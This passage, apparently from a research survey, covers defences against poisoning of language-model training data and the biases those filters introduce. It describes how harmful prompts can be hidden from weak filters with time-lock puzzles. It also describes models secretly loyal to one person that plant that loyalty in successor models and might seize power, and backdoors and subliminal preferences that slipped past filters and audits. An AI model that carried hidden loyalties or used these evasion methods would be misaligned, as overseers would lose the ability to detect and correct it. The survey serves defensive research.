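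### What cryptography proves about weak filters

Filtering also has theoretical limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model must either let some harmful prompts through or block many harmless ones. Their theorems concern a model's prompts and answers, not its training data.

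The main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that are quick to make but slow to open. One design takes a number and squares it over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two large primes. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that anyone else must do the squarings one after another, so using more computers does not help. The proof then works as follows:

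1. A malicious user locks a harmful request in a puzzle, and the result looks like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally chooses among likely words at random. The user lets the digits make those choices, so the prompt looks like any other from that program.
3. The filter cannot distinguish the digits from real randomness without opening the puzzle, and it doesn't have time to do that.
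4. The model recovers the digits from the words, opens the puzzle and obeys the request.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a model built to do this may be contrived. But they point out that attacks that once seemed contrived have since caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

Their other theorems cover stronger filters. If the model cooperates with the malicious user, by sharing a secret key or publishing a key for encrypting messages to it, then no filter with realistic computing time can spot the harmful prompts. By another theorem, even a filter more powerful than the model can fail to recognise harmful answers if neither of them can check whether an answer is harmful before it takes effect in the world.

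Only part of the main argument carries over to training data:

| Step | Does it apply to training data? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking text can hide a message | Yes, whatever the text is for |
| The filter has much less computing time than the model | Often, but only because developers choose cheap filters |
| The model finds the message and obeys it | No, unless someone has already tampered with the model |
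| The filter cannot observe the text's effects | Only partly, since developers can train a test model on the text |

A developer can screen the training data for a small model with a much larger one and take weeks over it, whereas a prompt filter has to be fast because a user is waiting. Training data filters also aren't subject to Ball and colleagues' argument about prompt filters, that anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. In practice, training data filters use much less computing than a larger model would. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. Having a model of the same size read the whole corpus once would take roughly a third as much computing as training on it, so stronger filters are possible but need far more computing.

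The third step is the main reason the theorem does not transfer. A model in training learns to predict text without solving any puzzles it contains, so a locked message would teach it little beyond what the text appears to say. In practice, poison has to influence the model through patterns in the words, and a filter with enough computing time could look for the same patterns.

The step could still apply if an attacker had already compromised the judge. It could then let through every document carrying a secret mark that no other filter could detect, much as the cooperating model recognises its user's messages. The theorems therefore do not rule out a good filter for training data, but they give another reason to worry about where the judge came from.

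### Hidden loyalties

In a January 2026 note, Forethought raises the concern that a compromised model might deliberately corrupt its successors. In one version, poisoned data gives a model a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests, which the model pursues all the time. In another, the model pursues the goal only after it sees a password. An insider could put the password into the company's code, and copies of the model could then pass it on to one another. Alternatively, the password might only switch off the model's safeguards, letting the insider use the model to plant a loyalty in later models.

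Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. If a secretly loyal model did most of a company's research, it could give every later model the same loyalty, and those models could eventually seize power. Forethought wrote in January that ordinary behavioural tests could probably still catch a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models get better at hiding things. Banerjee and Aarne share the fear, but they are unsure whether poisoned pretraining data could create such a sophisticated loyalty, because outsiders have little control over the result.

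Forethought suggests that an attacker may have a very strong advantage if they can practise against the company's defences. They can revise the poison until it passes and only then insert it, whereas without practice they would have to insert it without knowing whether it would be caught. An insider, or a model that helps to run the company's data pipeline, would be well placed to do this.

The note proposes testing this with experiments. One team would set up the best available filters and tests and then freeze them, while another tried to plant a hidden behaviour. The attackers would gradually get more help, such as larger amounts of poisoned data, unlimited practice against the frozen defences and access to the half-trained model. Once an attack succeeded, the researchers would freeze it and let the defenders respond. If the defenders could not recover, they would get extra protections,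 such as secrecy about the filter or records of where the data came from. If attackers win only when they can practise, Forethought advises restricting knowledge of the filter even within the company.

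## Biases that filters introduce

A filter can skew a training set even without an attack. Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of clean text about two groups of people, and a filter wrongly removes 2% of the text about the first group and 10% of the text about the second. The second group then has about 8% less text than the first. If the filtering were repeated at the same rates, as in Young's proposal, the second group would have less than half as much text as the first after ten rounds. An attacker who wanted the model to know less about the second group could deliberately produce the same corpus.

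### How innocent words become suspicious

The simplest kind of classifier treats each word in a document as separate evidence, weighted by how often it appeared in harmful and harmless examples:

odds of harm = starting odds × Πᵢ *p*(wordᵢ | harmful) / *p*(wordᵢ | harmless)

The groups that attract the most abuse are likely to lose the most innocent text to filters, because their names appear so often in the abusive examples. Suppose, for illustration, that "lesbian" appears in 8% of the harmful examples, mostly pornography and insults, and in 1% of the harmless ones. In a simple classifier that weighs each word separately, the word multiplies the odds of harm by 8. If "sex" multiplies them by 5, an article about sex education for lesbian teenagers goes from odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability of harm, to odds of 40 to 9, or 82%. More capable classifiers take some account of context, but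 they learn from the same labels.

The developers of C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, used a blocklist of mainly sexual words and removed any text containing even one of them. Dodge and colleagues examined the corpus in 2021 and found that such lists also remove non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, according to Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*.

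Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked at which terms triggered two such lists in web text that mentioned people by name. The most frequent match on the sexual list was "dick", which is also a man's name. On a list of hate terms, the five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

### Men, women and the choice of filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2, whose reports do not mention filtering harmful content. They also found that most developers do not release the code for their filters.

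They then applied seven filters to Common Crawl samples containing about 128,000 mentions of named people. In the table, "post-colonial" is their term for people from former colonies and from minorities such as African Americans. The two quality classifiers compare documents with Wikipedia or with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
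|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Hate-term list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the quality filters did the reverse. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm filters, but the quality filters change the corpus far more. By their figures, women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the sexual blocklist is applied, and 24.7% after the OpenWebText classifier is applied. Both changes are small compared with the existing imbalance.

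Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, and the researchers accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. The quality filters did not reliably remove toxic text. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3% of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### A dialect that filters remove

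In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language in pretraining corpora. Many African Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own grammatical rules and can leave out "is", as in "he running". The classifier detected it in as few as 0.007% of the documents in ordinary corpora, and in 0.0009% of those in the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu.

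C4's blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier assigned to African American Language. The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents, including 447,032 in the dialect by the classifier's count. The version with it has 365 million, including 280,604 in the dialect.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web pages in African American Language and in the variety of English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the pages in African American Language lower scores and so would be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

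However, the classifier that identified the dialect was not very accurate, and it was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. When three speakers of African American Language read a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used pages with a probability of at least 80%, so some of the low scores may have been correct because the pages were junk. The same problem affects the 37% figure. The direction of the bias is plausible, since earlier studies of toxicity classifiers also found it, but its size is uncertain.

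### An audit of seven systems

Stranisci and colleagues carried out the broadest recent audit. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and extracted sentences that mentioned someone's gender or region of origin. They then ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Guardrails do not normally filter training data, but these three resemble the LLM judges a developer might use to label documents, because they are 8-billion-parameter language models that apply a written list of harms.

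The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. The first four systems are pretraining filters:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Hate-term list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
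| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people at least about 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The agreement among the guardrails is striking because the organisations behind them are on different continents and define harm differently. However, the other three pretraining filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones, so the researchers' conclusion that every system over-flags marginalised groups goes too far.

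The percentages are also much higher than the rates at which these filters remove ordinary web text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the same blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions. The paper calculated the higher percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Percentages calculated this way can differ between groups even if a filter treats them equally. Suppose a blocklist flags 200 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag a further 200 about the first group but 60 about the second. The blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is then 50% for the first group (200 of 400) and 77% for the second (200 of 260), although it removes 2% of the sentences about each group.

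The paper's explanation cannot be entirely right either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, their rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but the rates for cisgender people add up to 77.3%. The audit is therefore better evidence that a pattern exists than of how large it is.

The figures for Central America are the most extreme, but they may not show much about how the systems treat the region in general. A list of mainly sexual words flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, perhaps because many came from sexual advertisements on a few similar websites. The paper does not report how many of these sentences there were, but each region it analysed had at least 50.

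A filter can flag sentences about one group more often than sentences about another without making any mistakes. If 2% of the sentences about one group and 6% of those about another were abusive, a perfect filter would flag the second group three times as often. Someone has to read the sentences to identify false alarms. Stranisci and colleagues had two people read 500 of the sentences, and these annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged and the annotators would have kept explains how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

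The 88.5% does not estimate how often filters err on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which would tend to include the hardest cases. Both annotators were linguistics students working as interns on the project. They gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect). The paper does not break down their verdicts by group, so it is unknown whether false alarms were more common for transgender people than for others.

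### What a model loses

Removing bad text can also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25%, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, worked best.

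The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two sets of prompts:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but became the less toxic of the two when both received any of these treatments. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and less well at higher shares. Strong steering also reduced how often an automated attack elicited harmful answers, to 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan text and 46% for the other model.

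Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = maxⱼ |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1, so *E*ᵢ is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it matches one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps heavily with concepts such as anger or medical vocabulary, steering against toxicity will damage those too.

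Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the researchers measured as loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss considerably, from 2.62 to 3.23. On the second set of prompts, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean model at a similar loss. Weak steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity to 20.09 with a loss of 2.65, while medium steering brought the clean model's to 20.41 with a loss of 2.72.

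Steering also works only against faults that developers can identify, such as insults. It doesn't work against a hidden backdoor, so the result doesn't justify leaving data known to be poisoned in a corpus.

Similarly, a model trained without text about misbehaving AI might behave better, as in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but it would also know little about how AI systems can fail. It would be of little use to researchers who study those failures or to a government that wanted to regulate AI. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than filtering in those experiments, and it avoids this loss.

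### Where people disagree

Some of a filter's removals are not clearly right or wrong. One sentence in Stranisci and colleagues' sample accuses the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners to gain voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the pretraining filters did. An annotator warned that removing it would lose a political point of view. Someone else might reasonably object that the accusation is false and stirs up hostility towards immigrants. A filter favours one of these views whether it keeps the sentence or removes it.

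The annotators' reasons often conflicted. They marked 41 sentences about sex work for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both sets included very similar advertisements. Deas and colleagues asked their three annotators, all speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics, which texts reinforced stereotypes about its speakers. Their agreement was no better than chance, so belonging to the affected group evidently does not settle such questions.

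Companies also define harm differently. Llama-Guard, which Meta based on its own usage policy, flagged some sentences that all four filters had passed, and 68.6% of these concerned intellectual property or privacy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled 22.8% of its flags in the same text as politically sensitive. A developer who used one of these models as a judge would adopt its maker's view of what is unacceptable.

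Standards of quality also involve values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' values can enter a model through their definition of good text, citing 2022 work by Gururangan and colleagues.

An unfiltered corpus is not neutral, because some people write far more on the web than others. A developer can make fewer disputed decisions by applying the moral criterion only where nearly everyone agrees, as with instructions for making nerve gas. On most political questions, the filter can keep sincere arguments from both sides. But it then offers little protection against planted political opinions, which are among the things a propagandist is most likely to plant.

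### xAI's plan to rewrite its corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, proposed rewriting training data, which goes further than filtering it. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his plan to have a new version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain on the result.

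Before the announcement, Musk had disputed Grok's statement to a user that more political violence in the United States had come from the right than from the left since 2016. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, Musk called this false and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although Grok had cited government sources.

Musk later said that Grok looks at a page, decides what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*). Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* adds that Musk meant this to apply to books, websites and every other form of information.

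The plan has a serious rationale. Web text contains many errors, and Musk argued that any model trained on uncorrected data absorbs too much "garbage". Some evidence also supports his complaint that Wikipedia leans left. Paoli cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones. The report called this "suggestive evidence" of bias, though the difference in tone could also reflect a difference in what the politicians did. Rewriting also has an advantage over deletion, since it can correct one false sentence and keep the rest of the page.

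Critics doubted that the aim was accuracy. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the rival AI company Cohere, told CNN that Musk was trying to make a model that reflects his own beliefs, and that removing so much data while adding a bias would almost certainly make the model worse. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had fired from Twitter, told Axios that other companies were having the same conversations in private. She argued that powerful models might need to be treated like utilities. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk's advisers had warned him he could not simply mould Grok to his views, and that he understood this.

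Elon Musk asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found many false claims in the replies, including that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios reported that some replies denied the Holocaust. A filter could remove these claims, but it would need a standard of truth that does not depend on the people who sent them.

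It is unclear whether xAI has trained a model on a corpus rewritten in this way. The nearest public example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Musk said Grok had gone through the million most popular Wikipedia articles to add, change and delete material. PolitiFact found that many entries were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that where entries differed from Wikipedia, their sourcing was worse. A year later, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors, but thought the site showed that AI is good at finding obscure facts.

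Grok learned from the kind of text it has to screen, so like any such model, it may confirm the errors it has absorbed. Its developers can change its judgement by further training, but then their own beliefs determine what counts as an error. Whether this corrects or skews the data depends on how slanted the original text was, if at all. Musk and his critics disagree about that, and there is no agreed reference corpus to settle it.

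### Auditing, publishing and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to measure a filter's false-alarm rate separately for each group before using it. With 400 clean documents about each of two groups, an auditor could distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, since the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. But people have to decide which documents are clean, and it matters who those people are. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting the affected groups about how training data represents them. Stranisci and Hardmeier report, as a notable exception, that the developers of the Dolma corpus have already tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

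Stranisci and colleagues also want developers to publish their word lists and how often those lists flag text about different groups. Outsiders could then challenge a rule or find a mistake, as PolitiFact could compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia because both are public. But publishing a filter also lets attackers test their poison against it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the written principles and the error rates for each group, but keep the classifier and its threshold secret. Readers could judge whose values the filter applies, and attackers would still have to guess what passes. A trustworthy auditor would need to supply the error rates, since the public couldn't check them without the classifier.

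A developer can also keep doubtful text and mark it. Li and colleagues tested two existing versions of this method. Each passage in the training data is labelled with either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether it is toxic, and the user's prompt then asks for non-toxic text in the same format. On one set of prompts, the labels reduced toxicity from 41.40 to 22.02 in one version and 18.99 in the other, about as much as strong steering of the clean model. On another set, they barely helped, reducing it from 31.15 to 28.32 and 30.09.

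Another option is reweighting, as in the gentler version of Young's proposal. If a filter has wrongly removed 10% of the clean text about one group and 2% about another, the developer can show the model the first group's remaining documents about 9% more often. This restores the proportions between the groups but not the missing content. If the filter removed mostly medical articles about transgender people, repeating the remaining celebrity news will not replace those articles.

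Reweighting can also reduce the influence of suspicious documents without discarding them, so a false alarm does less damage. But showing a model poisoned documents a tenth as often protects it little better than removing 90% of them, and the developer can do this only for documents the filter has flagged.

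## Checks beyond reading the text

The filters in the Phantom Transfer experiments missed at least 94% of the poison, because the text of each answer contained almost no sign of it. Other checks use information that isn't in the text, such as where a document came from, how training on it would change a model, and how the trained model behaves.

### Provenance

A provenance record lists where each document came from and who could have changed it. For a web page, a useful entry would include the address, the time of the crawl, the programs that cleaned and filtered the text, and the training runs that used it. For an answer written by a model, it would also include the model's name and instructions. An accurate entry would have exposed Phantom Transfer, because Draganov and colleagues had told the model that wrote the pro-British answers to love the UK. But an attacker who supplies a dataset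 is unlikely to keep accurate records.

Cryptographic hashes can make later changes to the record evident. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. Each entry *e*ᵢ contains a hash of the document's text, and the entry's own hash also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Altering an old entry therefore changes every later hash. If the company has given the latest hash to an outside party, an auditor can recalculate the chain and detect the change. The training program can also hash each document when loading it and reject any without a matching entry.

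This stops an insider or intruder from adding documents after the filter has run, an attack that no filter can catch. It fails if the attacker can also write entries, because the chain proves only that an entry hasn't changed since someone wrote it.

A record also doesn't protect against a poisoned public page. If someone plants praise for Citroën in a comment on a motoring forum, the entry will contain the forum's real address and the correct date, and the hash will match. The record helps only if someone later exposes the campaign. The developer can then use it to find every page from the same source and every model trained on any of those pages.

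Provenance can also strengthen other checks. Jürß and Liò's method of averaging over a dataset worked much better when they knew which model had written the poison, and a reliable provenance record would include that information.

Forethought, whose main concern is secret loyalties, sorts a company's defences into three plans:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
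| Prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker would have little need to poison data, because replacing the finished model with a disloyal one would probably be easier. Under Plan B, the attacker has to influence training but can insert data that nobody tracks. Under Plan A, the company can filter everything that goes into training and keep the data to guide its audits. Forethought also suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training, since an attacker with access to the partly trained model might tailor innocent-looking text to it.

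Forethought considers Plan B a stopgap at best. It thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could help them build the tracking system. But it would still give Plan B about 55% of new research effort, Plan A 40% and Plan C 5%, because companies are most likely to rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

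### Scoring a document by its effect

As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, by comparing texts that show the trait with texts that don't. They can then estimate whether a training example would push the model in that direction. For a prompt *x* with training answer *y*, the score is

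*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *v* is the trait's direction, *a* is the model's activations, and *y*′ is the answer the model would have given before training. The score is how much further the training answer lies along the trait's direction than the model's own answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training answer measures 3.1 for flattery. If the model's own answer measures 0.4, the score is 2.7, and training will probably make the model more flattering. If the model's own answer already measures 3.0, the score is only 0.1, and training will probably change the model's flattery very little.

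Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, credit this formula to Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They compared it with a faster version that leaves out the model's own answer, and with influence functions, which estimate how giving an example more or less weight would change the trained model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the faster version, 142 seconds with the full formula and about 1,160 seconds with influence functions. At those speeds, the same hardware would need about 1.8, 4.5 and 37 years to score a billion similar examples.

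Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four fine-tuning datasets. Half the examples in each were ordinary and half were bad, with faults such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the trained model substantially less "evil", as rated by an LLM judge. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole set. But the two activation-based scores became unreliable when the bad examples had little obvious connection to the trait. On a dataset of school maths mistakes, the version that needs less compute sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

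Some evidence suggests that measuring how training examples affect a model reveals information a reader would miss. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared influence functions with a rubric that rated how wrong and how assertive each piece of bad advice was. The scores were somewhat correlated, but filtering by influence worked better. The paper could not identify what made some examples more influential than others. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer would have to score the data again for each new model.

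Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used activations to predict what a model would learn from preference data. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, grouped related features, and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Across the dataset, these differences predicted the changes in the trained model with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

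The method found faults that apparently nobody had planted. Parts of Dolci, a widely used open dataset, rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on it. Another part encouraged flattery specifically in answers about physics. The groups of prompts behind such narrow habits often made up about 0.1% of the data, so someone reading a random sample could easily miss them.

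### Has anyone tried these scores on poison?

Several teams have tested such scores on planted data, but mostly on data whose faults are visible in the text. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote answers to 5% of the prompts to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. A model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tasks. The researchers weakened the traits during training, but they already knew what each trait was and had built a direction for it from separate examples. They were therefore testing the removal of known poison, which is easier than finding unknown poison.

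Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, came closer to a real search, since their filter does not need to know the trait. It looks at an example's gradient, which is the set of changes that would make the model more likely to give the training answer. The filter splits the gradient into its 16 strongest patterns of change and calculates how evenly they share its strength:

*H* = −(1/ln 16) Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

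Here *p*ⱼ is pattern *j*'s share of the total strength. *H* is 0 if one pattern accounts for all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because these examples train the model to give both an ordinary answer and a response to a trigger. In tests on four datasets with four kinds of backdoor, the filter caught every poisoned example. On one dataset, its F1 scores of 70% to 73% imply that it also removed 8% to 10% of the clean examples.

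The filter's detection rate was 100%, but every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, which a reader would surely have noticed. The result therefore doesn't show that the filter can catch poison that looks harmless.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They took lists of numbers from models that had been made to favor a certain animal, and compared the activations these lists caused in an unbiased model with the activations caused by the unbiased model's own lists. This is almost the same comparison as in the formula above, averaged over 512 examples from each source. The difference in activations contained no trace of the animal.

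Gradients did somewhat better. When Hadley and Gultepe biased the teacher towards an animal by altering its activations, the average gradient pointed slightly towards that animal, clearly in one model and weakly in another. When they instead instructed the teacher to love the animal, as in Phantom Transfer, they found no signal. They add that even the successful cases depended on knowing the right directions in advance. Kowal and colleagues derive the activation formula as a quick approximation to a gradient, and for hidden preferences the approximation may lose the gradient's already weak signal.

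Searching for the written instruction that best explains a dataset has so far been more successful at finding hidden traits, although this method cannot score single documents. Hu, Koyejo and Potts report that it still works when the biased data are mixed with unrelated data, and that it can detect attacks in which harmful fine-tuning examples are written in cipher.

### Questioning the trained model

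Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models after training. They asked each model four direct questions, including what its favourite thing was and to whom it was loyal. They also tried prefilled answers, in which the auditor writes the start of a reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues it. (The closed GPT models don't allow this.) An LLM judge then decided whether something was off. The plain attack made models favour Ronald Reagan, while the backdoored models favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The table shows how often the judge became suspicious:

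| Model | Direct questions, plain attack | Direct questions, backdoor | Prefilled answers, plain attack | Prefilled answers, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Direct questions made the judge suspicious of the plain attack every time, although filters set to look for exactly this poison had missed nearly all of it. But the judge usually failed to work out what was wrong, mentioning Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma, and none for the other two models. The comparison included only one clean model, Gemma, so it is uncertain how often the judge would have suspected a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo.

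A false-alarm rate of 30% also limits what a developer can conclude from a flag. If one model in 100 were poisoned, and the audit flagged every poisoned model and 30% of clean ones, only about 3% of flagged models would be poisoned.

Both methods did much worse on most of the backdoored models. Gemma was the exception, but the judge did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any backdoor audit, so something else must have led it to flag Gemma. Petri, which automatically audits models through longer conversations, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. On its 10-point scale for how much a model needs attention, models with the plain attack scored 6.2 to 7.8 under the standard instructions, and the clean model scored 6.4.

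An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by luck. If each prompt has a probability *q* of setting off the backdoor, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in 10,000, a thousand prompts have about a 10% chance of setting it off. A broad trigger, such as any mention of Reagan, is easier to find, but a long random password is practically impossible to guess.

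An auditor could use the training data to choose what to ask the model. If a check on the dataset suggested a leaning towards religion, for example, the auditor could ask about religion in many contexts. Forethought also proposes research on removing a password that nobody has found. The developer would plant ten other passwords, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it learned to ignore the attacker's as well.

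### Looking inside the trained model

An auditor with access to a model's activations may not need to provoke the bad behaviour. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations on ordinary prompts before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder to remove differences in style. In tests on four model architectures, this perfectly separated models fine-tuned on 1% harmful examples from clean ones. The harmful behaviour did not appear in the models' answers until more than 7.5% of the data was harmful, so an audit of the answers would have missed the problem at 1%.

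Hidden preferences may be harder to find. Blank and colleagues removed more than half of a student model's preference by undoing its shift in the single direction learned from its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found such a direction only when the teacher's activations had been altered. The words most closely associated with the student's shift then included "Cats" and "owl", from which an auditor could identify the preference. When the teacher had only been given an instruction, the words were meaningless or nearly so. The two teams used different models and defined the direction differently, which may explain the disagreement.

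*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that works without knowing the trait. The developer fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares how its parameters change. The skills learned should vary with the task, but a hidden trait should add much the same change each time. The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large relative to its variance. For example, three datasets might move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 along the direction for coding ability. The average divided by the variance is 1/0.02 = 50 for the trait and 5/6 = 0.83 for coding, so the trait stands out even though its changes are smaller.

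The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction until the model's output starts to mention the trait in unrelated conversations. This step is essential because the method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait. The developer must also know which datasets came from the same teacher, which again requires provenance. An attacker who poisoned only one of the datasets would violate the method's main assumption.

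### What a second check adds

If two checks each miss 20% of poisoned documents, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. That is true only if their errors are independent. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With both rates at 20%, this equals 4% + 16% × *ρ*. For a corpus with 2,500 poisoned documents:

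| Correlation between errors | Share missed by both | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 300 |
| 1 | 20% | 500 |

Adding the second check can also remove more clean documents. If each check wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, removing everything that either one flags can discard up to 2% of them.

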